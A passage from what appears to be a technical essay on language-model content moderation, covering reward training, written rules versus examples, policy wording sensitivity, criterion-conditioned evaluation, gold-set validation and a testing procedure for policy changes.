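Meta's researchers also used rewards to train models that receive the policy. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, worked on three of the company's own moderation tasks. In their method, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer earns a reward, for instance 1 for the correct label and 0 for the wrong one. Training makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

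advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

If six of eight answers are right, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 0.6 and each wrong one about −1.7. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that post.

This helps to explain why a very small training set could be enough. On one task, the researchers had a model label each of the 677 training examples six times and picked out the 61 on which its answers varied. Training on those 61 gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for training on all 677. Across the three tasks, models trained with rewards on a few hundred examples often matched or beat models fine-tuned in the ordinary way on tens of thousands. Needing so few examples would save a company a good deal of time. At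 Meta, policy staff label the first few hundred examples themselves, and expanding that set to a few thousand expert labels usually takes several months.

When the researchers rewarded only the correct label, the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50 and did little more than state the label. The researchers then also rewarded explanations of a suitable length and reasoning that another language model judged faithful to the policy. For one model, F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.61, though the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlapped.

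When the researchers fine-tuned a model on labelled examples before using rewards, it learned to write long, orderly arguments for the correct label, but these arguments sometimes had no basis in the policy. OpenAI likewise warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include rules that are not in the policy it received. A moderator therefore can't be sure that a sensible explanation shows how the model reached its verdict.

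Liu and colleagues did not test whether their trained models could follow a changed policy. A model that is given the same policy throughout training can learn it from the labels, as an ordinary classifier does, and make little use of the policy text. The study is good evidence that rewards help a model learn more from a limited number of expert labels, but it doesn't show that Meta could change a rule without retraining the model.

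### Rules or past decisions

A developer can also show a model past decisions and let it infer the rule. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* compared this approach with providing a written policy, using Bluesky posts, many of which contained images. One prompt contained definitions of the labels, Bluesky's community guidelines and detailed rules with exceptions, about 3,000 words in all. The other contained ten moderated posts for each label and ten safe posts.

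The table shows F1, measured against the researchers' own labels, on two sets of 1,000 posts. One is a random sample, and the other consists of posts that Bluesky had not moderated although they resembled ones it had.

| Model | Random, rules | Random, examples | Similar to moderated, rules | Similar to moderated, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
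| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Bluesky's existing system scored 0.22 on the random posts. It raised no false alarms but found only 12% of the violations. All the random-sample scores are imprecise because only 27 posts (2.7%) broke the policy. Finding one violation more or fewer would change Gemini's F1 by 0.02 or 0.03, so 0.60 and 0.59 are effectively the same score. The second set, where 34.6% of posts were violations, is stronger evidence for the same conclusion.

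Neither approach was clearly more accurate, so speed and cost are reasons to prefer rules. Gemma 4 took about 6.5 times as long to process posts with examples as with rules, mainly because the examples added many images to each prompt. For Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6, labelling the benchmark's 4,000 posts cost about three times as much with examples as with rules. Text-only examples would reduce this difference in cost.

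Both the rules and the examples were imperfect. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers took the detailed rules from Hive, a company whose software automates part of the moderation. The examples had Bluesky's own labels, and the researchers considered about 16% of a sample of moderated posts to be safe. Choosing as examples the moderated posts most similar to the one under review made the results worse, because the models then flagged too many posts. A harmless post may look suspicious next to dozens of similar posts that Bluesky had moderated.

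With only the label definitions, models flagged far more posts than the researchers did. Giving them detailed rules roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. This fits Röttger's result for human annotators, although that experiment measured agreement rather than accuracy.

*Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a version of precedent in which a platform changes its policy by editing a library of past cases, without changing the model or the prompt. This avoids the risk that a model misreads a newly worded rule. But if the platform decides to allow quoted slurs, someone has to find and correct every past case in which they were disallowed, which is a form of relabelling.

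### Safety training can get in the way

On the random posts, Llama Guard 4, a model trained specifically for moderation, scored an F1 of 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 when the researchers gave it Bluesky's policy instead. Llama 4 Scout, the general model they used for comparison, scored 0.44 with the same policy. Training on one fixed set of categories seems to have made Llama Guard less able to adopt another.

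Shieldstral should not have this problem, because its developers trained it to accept different policies. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model, with 3 billion parameters, can match or beat much larger classifiers with fixed categories. On random Bluesky posts, it found 96% of the violations but flagged 34% of all posts. Its F1 was 0.13, against 0.35 for its general counterpart. A platform that used it as tested would have removed hundreds of harmless posts along with 26 bad ones, though a higher threshold might make its flags more useful.

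General models also differ in how they apply a policy. Gemma 4 and another open model, Qwen 3.5, usually chose the same label, but when one labelled a post rude and the other labelled it safe, Gemma 4 tended to cite the policy's definition of rudeness and Qwen 3.5 its exceptions. Two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision in these cases, and their agreement was low (κ = 0.27). The policy is probably unclear at these points, and a platform could use disagreements between models to find such clauses and rewrite them, much as Chakrabarti's team used two wordings.

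### Guidelines written for people

Many organisations already have detailed guidelines for human annotators and would like to paste them into a prompt. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* tested this on a task outside moderation. GPT-4o had to mark every disease name in medical abstracts and assign each one to one of four categories. An answer counted as correct only if both the exact words and the category were right.

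| What GPT-4o received | F1 | F1 ignoring the category |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the task | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| The guideline written for people | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| The guideline after automatic revision | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| The guideline after revision by a person | 0.58 | 0.71 |

The guideline helped, and revision helped further, but even the best version stayed well below the researchers' target of 0.80. The second column shows that the person's revision improved the sorting into categories, but without the categories it did no better than the automatic revision.

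Some of GPT-4o's errors came from not following the original annotators' conventions. The annotators marked "tumour" as a disease because the medical vocabulary they worked from lists it as one, whereas GPT-4o often skipped it as a symptom. They also knew that "DM" can stand for myotonic dystrophy, for which GPT-4o would have used "MD". A model also has no access to a moderation team's unwritten decisions, for instance on a reply that contains only a quoted slur, unless the team adds them to the policy.

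Some developers now write the policy for the model from the start. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a definition of harassment more than 300 lines long, which a model reads in full for every conversation it labels. The developers kept a rule only if some borderline case would be unresolved without it.

### Turning a written policy into training data

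A platform that handles millions of posts an hour may not be able to run a model that reads 300 lines of policy for each one. It can instead have a large model label a set of training examples according to the policy, then train a small classifier on those labels. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) describes a detector for personal data whose developers wrote definitions of 12 categories and had GPT-5 Mini use them to label about 1.12 million texts from 77 public datasets. They read samples of the output during development and corrected the definitions when they found recurring errors.

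Anthropic goes a step further and generates the texts as well. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the word "constitution" for a written list of permitted and forbidden categories. They built classifiers that check what people ask a language model and what it answers, in the following way:

1. People write the two lists. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry.
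2. A language model that has no training to refuse requests writes questions covering all the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Another model removes any refusals that have slipped in.
4. The researchers vary the texts by machine, for example by translating and paraphrasing them.
5. They add ordinary harmless questions and answers, and fine-tune a classifier on the whole collection.

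The permitted list is meant to limit false alarms. If a hate speech policy were processed the same way, "using a slur to address someone" would be a forbidden category and "quoting another person's slur in order to object" a permitted one. The texts generated for both categories would contain slurs, so the classifier could not tell them apart by detecting slurs alone. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open classifier built on the same idea, divides its constitution into 2,940 subcategories and includes harmless near misses in each of its 29 harmful policies.

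Anthropic's improved classifiers raised the share of ordinary requests that its chatbot refused by 0.38 percentage points, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. When the rules change, the company can edit the lists, generate new texts and retrain, without asking annotators to relabel anything. This takes longer than editing a prompt, because the definition is again fixed in the classifier's weights.

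The weakness of this method is that the training data depends on the generating model's interpretation of each category. If that interpretation limits "quoting a slur in order to object" to formal news reports, the training data will contain no comments like the one about the bus, and the classifier may flag them. Invented texts can also be tidier than real posts. Before relying on such a classifier, a developer should have people label a sample of real content using the same policy and compare their labels with the classifier's.

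### How much the wording matters

When the policy is part of the input, its wording affects the verdict. Palla and colleagues at Spotify had GPT-4o-mini sort 2,115 users' playlist requests, which moderators had labelled, into categories such as hate, self-harm and "not violating". They wrote the same policy in several styles. A version with sections and bullet points gave the highest accuracy, and a wordy version gave the lowest.

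Two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, were right 78.9% and 79.0% of the time, but they gave different answers for some of the same requests. A developer who compared only these averages would miss that the choice of wording determined whether some users' requests were accepted or refused.

Adding new facts and examples to the policy raised accuracy on average, though not equally for every category, so longer policies are not necessarily worse. The wordy version was longer but gave the same information. This suggests that it is worth adding new borderline cases to a policy, but not restating what it already says.

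Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured the effect of wording more carefully, using models that judge whether an AI agent has behaved safely. They rewrote a policy without changing its meaning, and three annotators confirmed each rewrite. Models sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt is identical, so the researchers subtracted the share that changed on a repeat run from the share that changed after a rewrite. They also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change many verdicts.

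| Model | Changed on a plain repeat | Extra changes after rewording | Extra changes after moving the exceptions | Changed from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

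The third column averages three kinds of rewording. The fourth column shows one of the three on its own, in which the researchers gathered the exceptions in a section at the start. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the test, rewording changed no more verdicts than repeating the prompt did.

In Weng and colleagues' tests, a real change of policy altered between a third and two thirds of the verdicts, nearly always in the expected direction, while rewording altered a few per cent. The policy's meaning clearly affects the models' verdicts, and the figures don't support the paper's conclusion that the models respond to meaningless and meaningful changes with comparable strength. A few per cent is still a lot of verdicts on a large platform. Both effects would probably be smaller on ordinary traffic, because people had disagreed on half the cases in the main test set.

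Small models can be much less stable when the prompt changes. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 97% of the harmless items in one test set. The rate fell to 49% when the researchers reworded the instruction, and to 33% when they kept the wording but swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". The rewording hardly affected two other small models.

Models struggle with exceptions even when nobody moves them. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, gave models conversations along with policies of about 20 rules each and asked which rules the conversation broke. GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, named exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent. That fell to 35.3% when some rules created exceptions or extra conditions for others, and to 12.9% when the researchers rewrote the policies in terms of invented concepts.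 As in OpenAI's test, a single mistake makes the whole answer count as wrong. If errors were independent, these scores would mean the model got about 97%, 95% and 90% of individual rules right. A platform that only needs to know whether a post breaks any rule would see fewer errors than the whole-answer scores suggest, but a policy that relies on layered exceptions will lead to more errors.

### Changing a rule in practice

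Suppose a forum that has banned every spelled-out slur decides to allow quoted ones. With an ordinary classifier, the forum would have to find the training examples that contain slurs, relabel them and retrain. If the classifier takes the written policy as input, the forum can instead add one exception to the policy. The change can take effect the same day, and the forum can try several wordings before choosing one.

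The forum still needs some labelled posts to check the result. It should run the old and new policies on the same few thousand posts and read every post whose verdict changed. Suppose 60 verdicts change and 40 of those posts contain quoted slurs. The other 20 posts fall outside the new exception, so their verdicts changed because of the model's ordinary variation or a side effect of the wording. Running the old policy twice shows how many changes to expect from ordinary variation. The forum should also label a few dozen new posts with quoted slurs to check whether the exception failed to change any verdicts it should have. Palla and colleagues recommend recording every edit to the prompt and the reason for it, so that the platform can later trace a decision to the text in force at the time.

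A model that follows the written policy closely will also reproduce its gaps. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that ties its verdict to the active policy, so it may label dangerous content "safe" if no rule covers it. Like an annotator who has to follow the rule, such a model can let through a coded insult that the policy leaves out, even if it can interpret the insult. A platform can reduce this risk by also asking the model whether a post seems harmful in a way the policy does not mention, and sending such posts to human reviewers instead of removing them automatically.

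*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) objects that moderation also depends on deliberation, appeals and a community's values, which a prompt cannot replace. Palla and colleagues add that platforms may start to prefer simple rules because models apply them well, even when more nuanced rules would serve users better. Both risks are greater when nobody hears from the people whose posts were removed. Appeals show where a rule's wording no longer matches its purpose, and on a platform that uses a policy-conditioned classifier, a successful appeal can lead to a better rule within hours.

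## Testing which criterion the classifier applies

A successful appeal reveals a classifier's mistake only after a post has been removed. To find mistakes earlier, a platform has to test whether the classifier applies the intended rule, and a high benchmark score is weak evidence of that. Suppose a test set has 1,000 comments, of which 100 contain a slur. Ninety of those are attacks on someone, and the other ten quote the slur to object to it. Another ten comments are attacks without a slur. A model that flags every slur and nothing else has an F1 of 0.90 and classifies 98% of the comments correctly. But it misclassifies all 20 comments that contain a slur or an attack but not both, including any like the bus comment.

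This is a problem of validity. The developer needs to test the model on comments for which the tempting cue and the rule lead to different answers. Testing it on more comments in the same proportions would not solve the problem.

### Same content, different criterion

One way to build such a test is to keep the comment fixed and change the criterion. In the table, a model answers "yes" to all three comments under both criteria.

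| Comment | Contains a slur? | Attacks people for their race? | Model right under both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A racial slur aimed at another user | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The bus comment | Yes | No | No |
| A call to expel everyone of one race, without a slur | No | Yes | No |

The model labels two comments out of three correctly under each criterion, which looks like moderate skill. But it ignores the criterion, and it labels only one comment in three correctly under both. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) uses a three-item example with the same scores to introduce its main measure, which is how often a model gets both labels right on texts for which two criteria require different labels. A model that ignores the criterion scores zero because it gives the same answer twice. Tossing a coin for each answer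 would score 25% on average.

An ordinary classifier does not take a criterion as input, but a developer can still find out what it learned by testing it on texts labelled under two criteria. Where the two labels differ, the classifier's answer must match one of them. If it matches the label for "contains a slur" on 85 of 100 such texts, it is mainly detecting slurs, even if its developers call the score something else.

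### Appearance, intention and facilitation

Zhang, Peng and Loftin tested three criteria, based mostly on OpenAI's moderation categories:

- **Appearance:** sensitive wording, such as offensive, violent or sexual language, is explicit, repeated, severe or dominant.
- **Intention:** the author endorses or encourages harmful behaviour, or presses others to carry it out.
- **Facilitation:** the text gives practical instructions, or details specific enough to copy. Asking for instructions does not count.

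Existing benchmarks combine such criteria in a single label, so the researchers had to derive separate ones. They asked GPT-4.1 to score each text from 0 to 10 on six factors without seeing the criteria. The factors were sensitive wording, harmful theme, the author's support for what the text describes, step-by-step guidance, vivid detail, and the author's distance from the subject, for instance through criticism or neutral reporting. Fixed formulas then turned the scores into labels:

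- Appearance is violated if wording > 2.
- Intention is violated if theme > 3, support > 3 and support − distance > 2.
- Facilitation is violated if theme > 3 and either guidance > 4 or detail > 4.

If the bus comment scored 5 for wording, 6 for theme, 0 for support, 0 for guidance, 3 for detail and 9 for distance, it would violate only the appearance criterion.

The texts came from Civil Comments, OpenAI's 2022 test set, ToxicChat and X-Sensitive, a collection of social media posts about subjects such as drugs, sex and self-harm. Four language models judged every text under each criterion in separate prompts. GPT-5.2 matched the benchmarks' original labels on about 76 to 91% of the texts, depending on the dataset, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 77 to 90%. The next table covers only texts that required different labels under intention and facilitation, and gives the share on which each model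 got both labels right.

| Model | Civil Comments | X-Sensitive | OpenAI's 2022 set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 39% | 53% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 34% | 47% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28% | 22% | 38% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31% | 29% | 24% | 15% |

The researchers conclude that the models often merge intention and facilitation into one judgement. Their other figures suggest that models with similar scores can make different errors. Hardly any text in Civil Comments gave practical guidance, so when a comment's intention and facilitation labels differed, it nearly always violated only the intention criterion. Gemini found only 25% of the intention violations in that dataset, which accounts for its score of 25%. Llama found 62% of them but scored only 28%, so it must often have flagged the same comments for facilitation. It made the same mistake when a ToxicChat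 user asked how to kill someone and get away with it, a question that suggests harmful intent but contains no instructions.

Under the appearance criterion, the models mostly flagged too much. Gemini classified only 57% of Civil Comments correctly, although it detected 91% of the violations. At least one model flagged the saying "Life is a bitch but every dog has its day", which the formula allows because the wording is mild and incidental.

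### How far to trust the derived labels

The study's main weakness is that a language model scored the factors. The formulas can also depart from the criteria. The "detail" factor covers any vivid description, so a survivor's precise account of an assault could count as facilitation. Some of the intention violations that models missed are debatable. One commenter called Somalis Canada's least successful immigrants and refugees and asked why the country would want more of them. The formula counts this as a violation because GPT-4.1 gave it 4 for support. The models were asked whether the author was endorsing or encouraging harmful behaviour, and a careful reader could answer no.

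To check the labels, five people with research experience in language processing judged 200 texts, many chosen because the criteria required different labels. When a clear majority chose "safe" or "unsafe", their judgement matched the derived label in 82% of cases for appearance, 84% for intention and 98% for facilitation. Pairs of annotators agreed less often, at 70%, 71% and 83%. If the errors in the intention and facilitation labels are independent, both labels are right for about 82% of texts (0.84 × 0.98). Faulty labels could therefore lower a perfect model's score by about 18 points, which is far too little to explain a score of 17%.

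However, the annotators had better instructions than the models. Their guideline gave worked examples for intention and facilitation and covered all four combinations of the two, whereas each model received a two-sentence policy. The researchers kept the prompts short because real policies are often vague, and they acknowledge that clearer prompts might help. The study is therefore good evidence that these models don't reliably separate briefly worded criteria, but it doesn't show how they would do with the annotators' guideline. Newer models may do better with either set of instructions. The choice of thresholds matters less, since all four models still scored between 4% and 14% on ToxicChat with stricter ones.

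### The same test with images and changing rules

Tests on images produce similar results. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) paired 265 images with different combinations of 28 policies. A medical policy might allow nudity in an educational image, while a family policy blocks it. Three models recorded what each image showed, and fixed rules turned the majority's answers into labels. People who judged the examples without seeing these labels agreed with them 88 to 90% of the time. The table compares each model's F1 with the share of pairs in which it judged the same image correctly under both a policy that allowed it and one that blocked it.

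| Model | F1 | Both right |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL 3B | 59.2% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 20.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B after training on pairs | 76.9% | 72.1% |

GuardReasoner, a model built for moderation, had a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but almost never got a pair right. About half the examples broke the policy in force, so blocking every image would have given an F1 of about 67%. GuardReasoner's accuracy of only 52% is a clearer sign of the problem.

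The last row shows that training can fix much of this. Like CoPE, the model was trained on examples pairing the same content with policies that required opposite labels. Song and colleagues also added a penalty whenever the model's score for "unsafe" was not clearly higher under the blocking policy than under the allowing one. Without that penalty, F1 was 59.2%. The trained model also got 70.4% of pairs right on policies that were not in its training data.

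Averages for whole rule sets are harder to interpret. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 language models on the same 2,000 texts under four sets of rules. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 under rules for shopping reviews, which banned insults, and 0.51 under rules for esports chat, which allowed most of them. The researchers suggest that the model kept reacting to offensive words. That may be true, but precision also tends to fall when fewer texts break the rules, and insults were by far the most common violation. Counting how many of the newly permitted insults GPT-4.1 still flagged would separate the two explanations.

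Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, used a harsher test by swapping the definitions of "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal". If GPT-4 had followed the swapped definitions, its answers should have stopped correlating with the original labels, but the correlation fell only from 0.42 to 0.27. GPT-4 is an old model, and a platform would never define "normal" as hate speech, but the result shows how strongly a label's familiar name can influence a model's answers, even when the definition contradicts it. Testers can reduce this effect by using neutral names such as "rule A".

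### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two classifiers with the same accuracy can label the same post differently. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, fine-tuned a toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layer. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as the published model. On 34.2% of texts from four datasets, at least two of these versions gave opposite labels. The figure was 23.9% for the 16 versions they kept of a second classifier.

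A text counts towards the 34.2% if even one of the 35 versions disagrees with the rest, so the figure tends to rise as researchers train more versions. Two versions picked at random disagreed on 8.3% of texts, which is a better guide to how many verdicts would change if a platform retrained its model once. On the contested texts, the average split was about five versions against 30. For most texts, one verdict is much more likely than the other, so the models are less random than the coin-tossing judges Gomez and colleagues compare them to.

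The versions disagreed more on texts that had divided human annotators, but they also disagreed on some that annotators had labelled unanimously. The second classifier's versions disagreed more than twice as often on racist texts as on texts attacking women or men. The disagreement is partly due to the models' weak performance outside their own training data. The published version of the first classifier labelled only 58 to 68% of texts correctly in three of the four datasets, and versions of a more accurate model could not disagree as often.

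The researchers did not test whether the versions had learned different criteria, but their result matters to developers who do. A difference between one model trained on feature labels and one trained on violation labels may be due to the random seed, so the developer has to train several models on each kind of label to tell whether the labels caused it.

### Finding the step that fails

A wrong verdict does not show whether the model misread the post, misunderstood an exception or lacked information. In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) test for each of these problems separately. They broke public policies from platforms such as YouTube and Reddit into 93 individual rules and recorded 92 relations between them. For example, an exception for posts that condemn violence overrides a ban on showing it. They then gave 2,166 cases to ten models that read both images and text. The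 table gives macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the possible answers.

| Question | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Which individual rules apply to this post? | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| How do the rules affect each other? | 64.8% | 86.7% |
| Is there enough information to decide? | 64.5% | 88.9% |
| What is the verdict once the missing context is known? | 67.1% | 91.5% |

For the last question, the researchers kept each post the same and varied the audience and purpose. The best model gave the right verdict in every context for only 35.4% of posts, compared with 84.2% for the experts. As in the earlier testing with fixed content, the average score hides most of the failures.

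LLaVAGuard, a model trained for safety decisions, recognised banned content better than any other model but scored only 4.7% on a task that required it to name the relations between rules. Qwen2.5-VL, a general model of the same size, scored 25.6%. A model might apply an exception correctly without being able to classify it as an "override", so the low score is a reason to test LLaVAGuard on posts covered by exceptions, but it doesn't prove that LLaVAGuard would get them wrong.

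Spelling out the rules and how they relate helped little when models had to decide whether they had enough information. The largest gain was 5.5 points, and GPT-5.4's score fell by 3.8. A platform can't assume that a more explicit policy will make a model recognise when it needs to ask for context.

### Validating a model against expert labels

Platforms that use a language model to apply a policy need a reference for judging whether its labels are correct. They can use a gold set, which is a collection of examples labelled by the people who know the policy best. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this. Every day, Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks a policy, by having a language model label a sample of content using a prompt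 that contains the policy. Before Pinterest relies on a new or changed prompt, the model must reach a minimum score with it on a gold set labelled by policy specialists. Afterwards, people check a random sample of the model's daily labels, and Pinterest retests the model on refreshed gold sets in case the policy, the content or the model has changed.

The model nearly matched human reviewers, with accuracy within about 3.2% of theirs and F1 within about 0.5%. These are relative differences, so they don't give the actual accuracy of either the model or the reviewers.

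The gold set can also correct the estimate for the model's errors:

true share = (measured share − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

If the model flags 1.2% of views, finds 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless views, the true share of violating views is (1.2 − 1) / (80 − 1), or about 0.25%. Most of its flags are wrong despite the 1% false alarm rate. Pinterest usually leaves its published metric uncorrected and monitors the two error rates instead.

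A gold set chosen at random from ordinary posts has the same weakness as a benchmark. The platform has to add cases chosen to show which criterion the model applies.

### A test procedure

1. **Pair the criteria.** Write two versions of a rule that differ in one respect, such as whether quoted slurs are allowed. Have people label the same posts under both, using exactly the text that the model will receive. With 100 posts that require different labels, the share on which the model gets both right has a margin of error of up to 10 points. Add posts whose label should stay the same, or a model could pass by reversing its answer whenever the policy changes. *SingGuard* covers all four combinations of old and new label in its training data, and a test should do the same.

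2. **Make minimal edits.** Change a few words of a post so that the right answer changes, for instance by adding to the bus comment that the man had a point. Then make an edit that should not matter, such as changing the number of the bus. The policy can be edited too. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, deleted only the rules that a text broke, so that the right verdict became "safe". Qwen3 4B changed its verdict correctly in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard, a model trained to follow custom policies, did so in only 36%, and its accuracy fell by 7.4 points when the researchers merely reordered the rules. Count only posts that the model flagged at first, because a model that rarely flags anything will give the right answer after the deletion by default.

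3. **Test quoted speech separately.** Match hateful posts with replies that quote and reject them, as Gligorić and colleagues did, and leave the quotation marks out of some replies, since people often omit them online. Also ask the model whether the writer is using the words or reporting them. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of replies to hate and misinformation when it had mistaken a quotation for the writer's own words, and 4.5% when it had not. If the model recognises the quotation but still flags the reply, the problem is probably in how it applies the rule.

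4. **Repeat the training.** Train at least five versions with different seeds and give all of them the same tests. Report the range of scores and read the posts on which the versions disagree. With a model that takes the policy in its prompt, repeat the prompt instead.

5. **Relabel after a policy change.** An outdated gold set penalises a model for following the new rule. If 40 of 500 gold posts contain quoted slurs and the forum now allows them, a model that applies the new rule perfectly will score 92% against the old labels, while one that ignores the change can score 100%. Dong and colleagues produced new labels for every set of rules. A platform can save work by relabelling every post that the changed clause might affect and a random sample of the rest, in case the change reaches further than expected. It should keep the old labels with the policy version they belong to, so that it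 can still check past decisions against the rule that applied then.
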